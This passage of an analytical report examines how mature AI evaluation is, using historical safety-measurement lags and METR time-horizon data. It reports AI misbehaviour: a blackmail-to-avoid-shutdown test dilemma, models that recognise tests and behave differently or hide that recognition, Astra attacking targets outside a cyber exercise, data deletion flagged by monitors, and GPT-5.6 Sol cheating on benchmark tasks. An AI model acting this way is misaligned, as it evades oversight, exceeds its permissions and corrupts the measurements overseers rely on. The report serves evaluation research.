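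Different laboratories can also get different results on the same test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how its own results and those of Stanford's HELM project ranked the same models on 14 tests. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten tests and 0.25 on the other four, where 1 means identical rankings. Those four required a written answer that exactly matched the key, and HELM had first shown the models worked examples, which probably changed how they formatted their answers. Both averages are rough because the two projects had only three models in common, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

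Error bars are still uncommon in published research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kelly and colleagues do report error bars. The models in second and third place scored 86.9% and 85.8%, each with a margin of error of more than 5 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

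### What do the tests measure?

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), the later version of their paper on measurement, gives an example of turning a vague concept into a number. A company wants to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. That idea covers many groups and many definitions of "demeaning", so the company first narrows it to particular groups and observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It then needs an instrument, for example written guidelines for people who read the output and count each pattern. These counts are added together to produce the measurements.

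Separating these four levels helps people see what they disagree about. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, for example, the fault is in the definition, and more careful counting will not fix it. Members of the groups concerned can debate the definition without knowing anything about software. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, argue that testers should define the context of use and the scoring metric with the same care. Clear definitions do not make a test valid, but they give critics specific choices to check.

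Most published tests provide less than that. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts reading the papers.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the test measures | 78% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

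Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". The 53% is also generous, because even a suggestion that the design reflected what users want could count as evidence. However, two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect), and the review does not cover tests published since 2024 or those that companies keep private.

The review gives an example of a reasonable-looking test that can mislead. Researchers often test models on AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

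Desai and colleagues checked validity as psychologists do, by seeing whether tests of the same thing give similar results. They ran 53 models on 56 tests and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Among the rest, safety tests with the same label often gave dissimilar results. For tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

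Among tests of abilities, rankings on "reasoning" tests matched rankings on "knowledge" tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other "reasoning" tests, so the two labels may describe the same thing. Scoring method also predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as the labeled concept did.

In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A company could therefore improve its model's bias score by making the model better at reasoning, and BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report.

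Desai and colleagues caution that low correlations between safety tests do not necessarily mean the tests are poor, because "safety" may cover several unrelated properties, each of which a test could measure well. The method also found tests that behaved as their labels implied. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, as researchers had expected when they designed separate tests for the two. But a regulator who wanted to set a limit on bias would still have to choose between tests that rank the same models differently.

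### Do scores forecast behaviour?

A company can stop a test from predicting a model's real behaviour by training the model for that test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

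The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, and its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of examples brought it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that used other situations. The researchers then trained the model on a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. This lowered the rate on the test by as much as the large set had, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit.

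The training that least resembled the test was more effective and took fewer resources. The test score alone could not distinguish the two models. Anthropic had trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Evaluations rarely involve real users. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. In 2025 METR ran one of the few direct checks of whether good scores carry over to real work. It randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 programming tasks that 16 experienced developers already had to do. The developers expected to save time, and the models available then scored well on programming tests, but the tasks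 took 19% longer with AI. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the same design would still work.

Companies are also trying to make their tests more like real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test that replayed 54,218 tasks OpenAI employees had earlier given to AI coding agents. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step and had the new model take that step, while another AI simulated the files and programs the model was working with. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

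Real tasks are a better basis for evaluation than invented dilemmas. When OpenAI asked an AI judge to pick out the real version of each task, the judge chose Astra's simulated version 43% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The misbehaviour rate measured in simulation is still a forecast, and it includes only the misbehaviour that the monitor detects. OpenAI would need to validate the forecast by comparing it with how often Astra misbehaves on real tasks after release.

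### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test. AI models can do it without anyone intending them to. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers count how often that reasoning mentions that the situation might be a test. OpenAI published these rates, some of them from Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception:

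| Situation | Model | Reasoning mentions a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed employee tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed employee tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original employee tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

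The realistic tasks raised much less suspicion than Apollo's tests did, which is a good reason to use them. Some of the gap between the last two rows may come from differences between the models, since Astra was not tested on the original tasks.

Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra in some of its tests, but did not consider this substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. OpenAI found some reassurance in its replayed tasks, because Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test.

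That comparison works only if models write down their suspicions. They don't always, as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The researchers applied it to a long simulated conversation with a user who had become emotionally dependent on the model. Its output repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model treated the simulated user well throughout, but nobody can be sure it would have treated a real user the same way.

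A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In other conversations, output from the same tool suggested that the model had decided the setting was fake before it took an action it had no permission to take. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

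Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated, before acting, that parts of their surroundings were simulated. The institute is running more experiments to find out how much this belief matters.

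Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did, but that recognising them had so far had modest effects on its behaviour. The company has been less confident about particular tests. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), it declined to publish full results for the blackmail dilemma and two similar ones, because Haiku had often said that it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. Haiku was also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on cases like these, which may have made them easier to recognise.

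### What the law requires of a test

The main legal duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). The Act does not specify the protocols or what result is good enough.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is a surrogate measure, used in place of a test score. Regulators can find out how much computing a company used before anyone tests the model, and larger models have generally been more capable. However, two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

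In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set their own risk levels, test their models against those levels and report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but it doesn't have to do either when a model reaches a particular score.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and, when they release a model, to summarise how they assessed its catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. These laws make evaluations public but don't set a pass mark.

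The US government has required less. A 2023 executive order made developers report safety test results to the government, but that requirement ended in 2025. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from releasing advanced AI until they had taken part in a federal testing programme.

China comes closest to approving AI based on test scores. Chatbot makers there must register with the government before offering a product to the public, and a technical standard from February 2024 sets the passing scores. At least 90% of a sample of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Much of the testing concerns political content, so a high score does not show that the model is safe in other ways. Like the card industry's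 rule on software flaws, the standard applies the same cut-offs to every product without evidence that products that meet them cause less harm.

Elsewhere, companies make most of the decisions based on evaluations. OpenAI's policy describes a "Critical" level of skill in cyberattacks. When testing led OpenAI to conclude that Astra had reached that level, the company tightened security even for its own staff's use of the model. But OpenAI was judging its own product, whereas the US military, which made handling tests binding for aircraft, was a buyer that could turn an aircraft down.

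A company can also set a result aside. In one of Anthropic's tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training planned and ran fictional influence campaigns. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top of the test and the people they manipulated were simulated. Both reasons are sound, and the company deserves credit for publishing the score, but a threshold that the developer can waive after seeing the result does not bind a company the way a failed drug trial does.

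### The public institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to improve these tests. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST where Keller and colleagues work. They list many basic questions as still open, including how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training, when one AI can be trusted to grade another, and how to combine results from different tests. They also want repeatable ways to measure effects outside the computer, such as whether AI helps people carry out realistic laboratory work.

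Britain founded its institute in November 2023. It tests models and publishes free software called Inspect, which lets other laboratories run the same evaluations. This should make results easier to repeat, since many of the disagreements described above came from small differences in set-up, but it does not remove the cost of running the evaluations. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even though two companies let the project use their models for free.

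Neither government gave its institute the power to refuse a model. The institutes depend on companies for early access, and the companies decide how much to give. Apollo, which is private, also depended on the company for access to Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing.

An international network has linked the institutes since November 2024. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers led evaluations of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how to get comparable results. Such exercises resemble the multi-laboratory trials that the OECD expects for a new chemical test, although AI testers have to repeat them for models that may be obsolete within a year. In December 2025 the members renamed the network, replacing "safety institutes" with "measurement, evaluation and science".

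### The dates for AI

Capability tests reached the milestone of a repeatable method in 2022, when HELM published a standard procedure for running the same questions on many models. This date is generous, because the evidence that another laboratory can match HELM's rankings comes from three models and holds mainly for multiple-choice questions. Safety tests have not reached this milestone, because their results depend on how testers treat refusals, how much reasoning they allow the model and whether the model treats the situation as real.

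No one has validated either kind of test against outcomes in real use. OpenAI's replayed tasks could become the first step toward validation if the company publishes how well results on them predicted what happened after release.

| Measure | Wide deployment | First binding safety law | Repeatable method | Validated method | Binding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability, fixed questions | 2020 or 2022 | 2024, EU | 2022 | Not yet | Not yet |
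| AI safety | 2020 or 2022 | 2024, EU | Not yet | Not yet | 2024, China, chatbot answers only |

Both rows are censored because AI evaluation had not reached the discovery or maturation milestone by December 2026. Both lags are therefore more than 4 years counted from ChatGPT's release, or more than 6 counted from GPT-3's.

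## The lags compared, and what base rate they give

The table below lists the dates and lags for every case. If a case has two reasonable starting dates, the table gives both lags, the longer one first. The sign > marks a censored case, in which the wait had not ended by December 2026.

| Case | Wide deployment | First safety law | Repeatable method | Validated method | Binding use | Maturation lag (years) | Discovery lag | Adoption lag |
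|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1906 or 1935 | 1938 | 1948 | 1948 | 1970 | 64 or 35 | 42 or 13 | 22 |
| Aircraft handling | 1914 or 1936 | 1926 | 1941 | 1942 | 1942 | 28 or 6 | 28 or 6 | 0 |
| Metal fatigue | 1914 or 1936 | 1926 | 1954 | 1954 | 1956 | 42 or 20 | 40 or 18 | 2 |
| Failure probability | 1914 or 1936 | 1926 | 1960s | Not yet | 1982 | >112 or >90 | >112 or >90 | Negative so far |
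| Software, modest reliability | 1965 | None | 1972 | 1986 | Not yet | >61 | 21 | >40 |
| Software, very high reliability | 1965 or 1988 | 1982 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | >61 or >38 | >61 or >38 | Not started |
| Computer security | 1970 or 1995 | 2024 | 2019 | 2023 | 2007 | >56 or >31 | 53 or 28 | −16 |
| Bank stress test | 1900 or 2000 | 1863 | 2025 | 2017 | 2009 | 125 or 25 | 117 or 17 | −8 |
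| HIV viral load | 1987 | 1938 | 1996 | 1997 | 1997 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Car emissions, road | 1925 or 2000 | 1970 | 2016 | 2014 | 2017 | 92 or 17 | 89 or 14 | 3 |
| AI capability, fixed questions | 2020 or 2022 | 2024 | 2022 | Not yet | Not yet | >6 or >4 | >6 or >4 | Not started |
| AI safety | 2020 or 2022 | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet | 2024, China | >6 or >4 | >6 or >4 | Negative so far |

The security row combines CVSS, which the card industry made binding in 2007, with EPSS, the validated measure, which no regulator requires. The emissions row leaves out the laboratory test, which has been binding since 1972 but did not show what diesel cars emit on the road.

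Computer security is the only field in which the first broad safety law came after a validated measure, and it came just one year later. AI has followed the usual order, with a European law in 2024 and no validated test yet. After an amendment this year, many of that law's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028 (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*).

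Most of the delay came before a method was validated. Regulators or buyers then took three years or less to require it for handling, fatigue, viral load and road emissions. They took 22 years for medicines, and they still don't generally require reliability figures for ordinary software, 40 years after researchers showed that they work. In an older case, the naval surgeon James Lind published a comparison of six scurvy treatments in 1753 in which oranges and lemons did best, but the British navy did not supply citrus until 1795, according to Junod.

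Adoption can be slow even when experts agree. In May 2010, a group of FAA advisers recommended consistent rules for hidden failures, such as a backup pump breaking unnoticed. European regulators adopted the recommendation in January 2020, and the American rule followed in 2024, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

### How far the dates can move

The choice of starting date matters most for the bank stress test, whose maturation lag is 125 years from the earlier date and 25 from the later one. The later dates make a fairer comparison with AI, because AI's starting date here is the release of ChatGPT, not the first neural networks of the 1950s.

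But we chose the later start dates with hindsight. We measure the lag for stress tests from 2000 because we know which kind of bank caused the trouble in 2008. A historian in 2060 might measure AI's lag from whichever later product turned out to be dangerous, and so get a shorter lag for AI too.

Some end dates are also on the early side. Harper and Cooper explain that early test centres used different scales for pilots' opinions and that people interpreted the ratings very differently. The final version of a common scale appeared in 1969. If aircraft handling had no repeatable method until then, its lag is 55 or 33 years, depending on the start date.

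For fatigue, the 1956 rule let makers choose the fail-safe approach, which required no full-scale fatigue test. The FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011) says most airliners certified in the 1960s and 1970s took this option. Full-scale test evidence became a general requirement in 1998, which would make the lag 84 or 62 years.

### Working out the base rate

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The average lag of the six finished cases is an unreliable base rate because it leaves out every unfinished case, and those include the longest lags. That average is 19 years, counted from the later starting dates, and would put the maturity of AI evaluation in about 2041.

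In a simple model that uses both kinds of case, every unfinished case has the same chance of finishing in any year. The best estimate of that chance is the number of finished cases divided by the total number of years that all the cases spent waiting.

Take one measurement from each of the four main fields: controlled trials of medicines, aircraft handling, very high software reliability and computer security. Only the first two have finished. Counting from the earlier dates gives

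2 ÷ (64 + 28 + 61 + 56) = 2 ÷ 209 = 0.96% a year

and the chance of finishing within ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0096)¹⁰ = 9%

The next table repeats the calculation with the later dates and with more cases.

| Cases counted | Earlier dates | Chance within ten years | Later dates | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four main fields | 2 finished in 209 years | 9% | 2 in 110 years | 17% |
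| Also stress tests, viral load and road emissions | 5 in 436 years | 11% | 5 in 162 years | 27% |
| Also fatigue and failure probability, as separate cases | 6 in 590 years | 10% | 6 in 272 years | 20% |

Applied to AI, these figures give a 9% to 27% chance that evaluation matures by the end of 2036. The chance reaches 50% after 22 to 72 years. The four years that have already passed for AI don't change these estimates, because the model assumes that evaluation which hasn't yet matured is as likely to do so in its fifth year as in its first.

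The 27% is probably too high, since the stress test and viral load were included because they were fast. Including the three aircraft properties but not the three extra cases gives a ten-year chance of 8% or 13%. Using the stricter end dates for handling and fatigue lowers the 20% in the last row to 16%. A ten-year chance of 10% to 20% is a reasonable summary of the historical record.

A validated test would still be useful even if no regulator required it, and the record is a little more encouraging for tests of this kind. Seven of the nine cases in the last row of the table have a validated method. The same calculation gives a 12% or 26% chance of reaching one within ten years.

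### How much can so few cases tell us?

The lags give a very imprecise base rate. With only two finished cases in 209 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ten-year chance runs from about 1% to 30%.

Even that interval assumes the cases are independent, and several are not. Measurement of failure probability and of very high software reliability are both unfinished because nobody can observe enough flying to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. HIV viral load matured quickly partly because the FDA already had the power to refuse ineffective drugs. Because of these shared causes, the nine cases provide less information than nine independent ones would, and the real uncertainty is wider than the interval shows.

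The choice of famous cases could bias the rate in either direction. Adding insulin, whose strength became measurable within about three years, to the table would raise the rate from 20% to 23%. If historians have overlooked ten more successes as quick as insulin, the rate should be about 42%. If they have instead overlooked ten products that went 50 years without a good test, it should be about 7%. Nobody has a list of all the technologies that ever needed a safety measurement, so we can't say which kind of omission is more common.

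The model with a constant yearly chance of finishing is easier to check. If we count from the later dates, two of the nine cases (22%) finished within ten years, close to the model's 20%. Five finished within 25 years, while the model predicts about four. The model fits fairly well, though nine cases are too few to test it strictly.

There is also little sign that measurement has sped up over the decades. The four cases that reached wide deployment before 1980 finished at a rate of 2.0% a year, and the five later ones at 2.5%. A single extra success or failure would erase the difference.

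A bigger problem is that the average may not describe any actual field, because the cases could mix measurements that take a few decades of work with others that are close to impossible. Excluding the two cases that depend on one-in-a-billion failures raises the ten-year chance from 20% to 35%, and for those two it may be near zero. The estimate for AI evaluation therefore depends heavily on which group it belongs to, and we can't determine that from the average.

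### Are calendar years the right clock?

Years may be a poor measure of progress. Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, dates the work on flying-quality specifications from 1918 to 1943. But the work stalled from 1927 to 1935, and the NACA did most of its full tests between 1938 and 1941. If the number of aircraft tested is a better measure, most of the work happened within a few years.

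Funding was just as uneven. According to Junod, American funding for medical and scientific research grew from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968. Without adjusting for inflation, annual funding near the end of the adoption lag for medicines was over 15 times what it was near the start.

Engineers studying metal fatigue may have had to wait for aircraft to build up flight experience. Until airliners like the Comet had made hundreds of flights with highly pressurised cabins, engineers had no service failures against which to check a fatigue test of such a cabin. More funding before 1952 could have bought a better test, but not the service experience needed to validate it.

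A field that can run its experiments faster, or spend more on them, could therefore mature sooner than the base rate suggests. It would still have to wait for the real-world outcomes its tests are supposed to predict.

### Earlier estimates measured other things

The best-known list of such lags is *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, by the writer Gwern. It defines regulatory lag as the time between a technology becoming feasible and governments regulating it. It estimates lags of about 30 years for computer hacking, more than 6 years for self-driving cars and more than 5 for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second.

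These lags show how long laws took to arrive, and a law doesn't always need measurement first. Congress could make breaking into a computer a crime without anyone measuring how secure computers were. The lags also depend on which dates are used. People learned to trick the telephone network into giving free calls in the mid-1960s, and the main American laws against hacking date from the mid-1980s, about 20 years later. The lag is about 25 years if it runs to the first large wave of prosecutions, in 1990. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998 but was marginal until 2005, so by 2013 its lag was more than 15 years or more than 8, depending on the start date. "More than 5" years is true in both cases but not very informative.

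Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals*, which is closer to the subject, divides the growth of a field into three phases, using aviation as the model. In the nascent phase, at the start of the twentieth century, pioneers were mostly trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. In the maturation phase, from about 1920 to 1950, companies and governments began to agree on basic standards. In the mature phase, after about 1960, regulators enforced detailed rules backed by statistics.

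Apollo offers this as an analogy and doesn't calculate a lag from it. Treated as an estimate, it implies that a field takes about 40 years to mature once its maturation phase starts. That describes aviation as a whole fairly well, but it hides the differences between the three properties in the table. Measurement of handling matured in 1942, while the one-in-a-billion figure, the most statistical part of the system, still hasn't been validated. A single field also can't show how much the lag varies between fields.

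Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, reports much shorter lags for older industries. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX about four and a half months after its first crash, and acted about four months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. By contrast, Wedd reports that in March 2026, more than 40 months after researchers described prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads), no law specifically required companies to defend against it.

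The comparison is uneven because the lags for AI are measured from when researchers described a weakness, while those for aviation and nuclear power are measured from an accident. The short lags also depend on institutions that took decades to build. Aviation authorities could ground the 737 MAX in months because laws, inspectors and accident investigators were already in place, and nobody needed a new measurement to see that two nearly new aircraft had crashed. Gwern mentions an even faster response, in which the main American stock market regulator published rules for pausing trade in individual shares about five weeks after the "flash crash" of May 2010. These lags show how quickly an established regulator can react, but they are weak evidence of how long a new field needs to develop its tests.

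Liu gives no historical figures but separates the time before the effects of robots become reliably visible to public institutions from the time those institutions then take to respond. This resembles the division here between discovery and adoption. Liu counts a response only if it has real force, for example by changing an enforceable duty or delivering money, so a public statement does not count.

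### What the cases have in common

Disasters preceded many of the rules. Poisoned medicine led to the 1938 drug law, thalidomide to the 1962 drug law, the Comet crashes to the 1956 option for fatigue, and the financial crisis to the stress test. But disasters advanced the law more than the science. Junod writes that the FDA's authority grew after public health disasters, while the methods for testing drugs "did not accelerate in tandem". Bren reports that the FDA's Robert Temple recalled that most people did not know how to run controlled trials when the 1962 law required them.

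Some progress needed no disaster. An order for a large new airliner revived the work on handling. In November 1976, the FAA gave notice that its fatigue rules might need revision because of technical advances, according to its *Damage-Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure*. This was before the 1977 Boeing 707 crash that is often linked to the change to damage tolerance. British authorities had limited the working life of some fail-safe aircraft, including the 707, in the early 1970s. Progress can also be slow after a disaster. After the roof tore off the Aloha Airlines 737 in 1988, the FAA took until July 1993 to propose its rule on widespread cracking, according to the Federal Register (1998), and nearly five more years to finish it.

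A quantity is also easier to learn to measure if it stays the same. A copy of HIV's RNA is the same thing in every laboratory, and so was the reference powder for insulin. AI testers have a harder job. Weidinger and colleagues observe that benchmark developers expect their benchmarks to lose much of their value within months.

Yet a stable quantity doesn't guarantee that measurement will mature quickly, and it isn't strictly necessary either. Nitrogen oxides are well defined, but a valid road test for diesel cars still took 14 years from 2000. Handling has the shortest lag in the table if we count from 1936, even though it was a vague idea on which expert opinion had reversed. Attackers' habits keep changing, but FIRST can still forecast attacks because it retrains its model.

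Quick outcomes make validation easier. The streptomycin trial found a clear difference in deaths after six months, and the frozen blood samples let researchers check viral load against illnesses that had already happened. Very high software reliability is hard to validate because the failures that would test a prediction almost never occur. In computer security, attacks on new flaws often come within weeks, but researchers still took 28 years from 1995 to validate a forecast. For most of that time, the records of attacks belonged to private companies that had little reason to share them.

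The remaining factor is the power to demand data. Every finished case had an institution that could insist on evidence or refuse the product. This is partly true by definition, since a measurement doesn't count as finished until someone makes it binding, but that power also often helped researchers find a valid method in the first place. The aircraft used to develop Gilruth's requirements came mostly from the Army, and later also from private companies at the request of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a government body. Bank examiners could see loan records that no outside researcher could.

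Car emissions are the clearest counter-example. The EPA could block the sale of any car that failed its test, but a university team with no legal power over Volkswagen exposed the test's weakness. The team could do this because anyone can obtain a diesel car, put instruments in it and drive it on a public road.

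## Whether AI evaluation can mature before capabilities outrun it

Researchers often warn that AI capabilities are outrunning the tests, but this is hard to check without a definition. Here, capabilities outrun a test if the test stops being informative before anyone has validated it. A capability test stops being informative when the best models score so close to the top that testers can't tell them apart, or can't rule out that they would succeed at harder tasks. A test's useful life is the time from its release to that point. If the useful life of tests is 18 months and validating one takes three years, regulators will never have a validated test that is still informative about the models on sale.

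### How long tests last

MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, came out in September 2020. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, reports that no model trained before 2020 scored significantly above the 25% expected from guessing. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90%, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. By then, MMLU had been useful for telling the best models apart for a little over three years.

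METR's tests have stayed useful for less time. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first do the tasks, most of which are in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. A model with a five-hour horizon would finish about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

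METR published the first version of its task suite in March 2025. By November the best models could already complete many of the tasks, and METR was building longer ones, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). On 29 January 2026 METR (2026) released an enlarged suite, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that it had to build much longer tasks. By early March the suite was nearly saturated, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Only five of the tasks took people 16 hours or more, and on 8 May METR added a warning that its measurements above that length were unreliable.

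| Test | Release | End of useful life | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023 | 39 months |
| METR's first suite | March 2025 | January 2026, when METR replaced it | 10 months at most |
| METR's enlarged suite | 29 January 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 14 weeks |

Nobody validated any of the three against real use in that time, so capabilities outran all of them. Among historical tests that did not count the harm directly, the fastest to be validated were those for aircraft handling and HIV viral load, which took about a year after the method became repeatable. MMLU lasted long enough for a study of that length, but nobody did one, and METR's enlarged suite did not last long enough.

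The replacement came out on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements. By then METR had been building longer tasks for at least a year, although some of the early ones probably went into the January suite. For the 28 weeks after the May warning, METR had no reliable public measure of the best models' time horizons.

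METR did try to measure one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, but the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these results robust.

### What a longer-lasting test would need

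If the best model's horizon is *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, a suite that can measure horizons of up to *H* hours should last

*d* × log₂(*H* ÷ *h*) months

According to Cotra, the longest horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, models should have taken about six months (3.6 × log₂(16 ÷ 5)) to reach the enlarged suite's 16-hour limit. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached it in just over three months.

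Faisal also reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. If the doubling continues, a new suite would need tasks of about 400 hours to last one year and about 4,000 hours to last two. A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so timing someone on a 4,000-hour task would take about two years, by which time the suite would be obsolete.

METR can ask experts to estimate the times instead, as it already does for some tasks, but estimates add error. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So METR's data are better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of how long they are.

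Combining many tests is another way to make a measure last. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale, so harder ones can measure progress after easier ones saturate. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 11 November newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, or a little over four months of progress at the usual pace. At that pace, a single benchmark that could tell models apart across a 14-point range would last about a year if it were released just as the best model reached the bottom of the range.

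The index is itself uncertain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, which Epoch later revised to 169, a change equivalent to about 11 weeks of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any such conversion, because a unit on a capability scale doesn't represent a fixed amount of improvement the way a degree represents a fixed amount of warming. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data, where tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

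These problems make it hard to say exactly how fast capabilities are growing, but the tests still don't last long enough. One suite lasted 14 weeks, and even a year would have been too short.

A more promising approach is to validate a method for making tests instead of each test. FIRST does something like this when it repeatedly retrains its model for forecasting software attacks and checks each version against later attacks. If the time horizons from three successive METR suites all predicted how well models did real work, a regulator could reasonably place some trust in the fourth suite on the day it came out.

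In one early check of that kind, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not matter much, because one could divide by it, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Some of the gap may come from extrapolation, because Naam used horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index, not ones that METR had measured.

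### Why AI evaluation could mature faster than older fields

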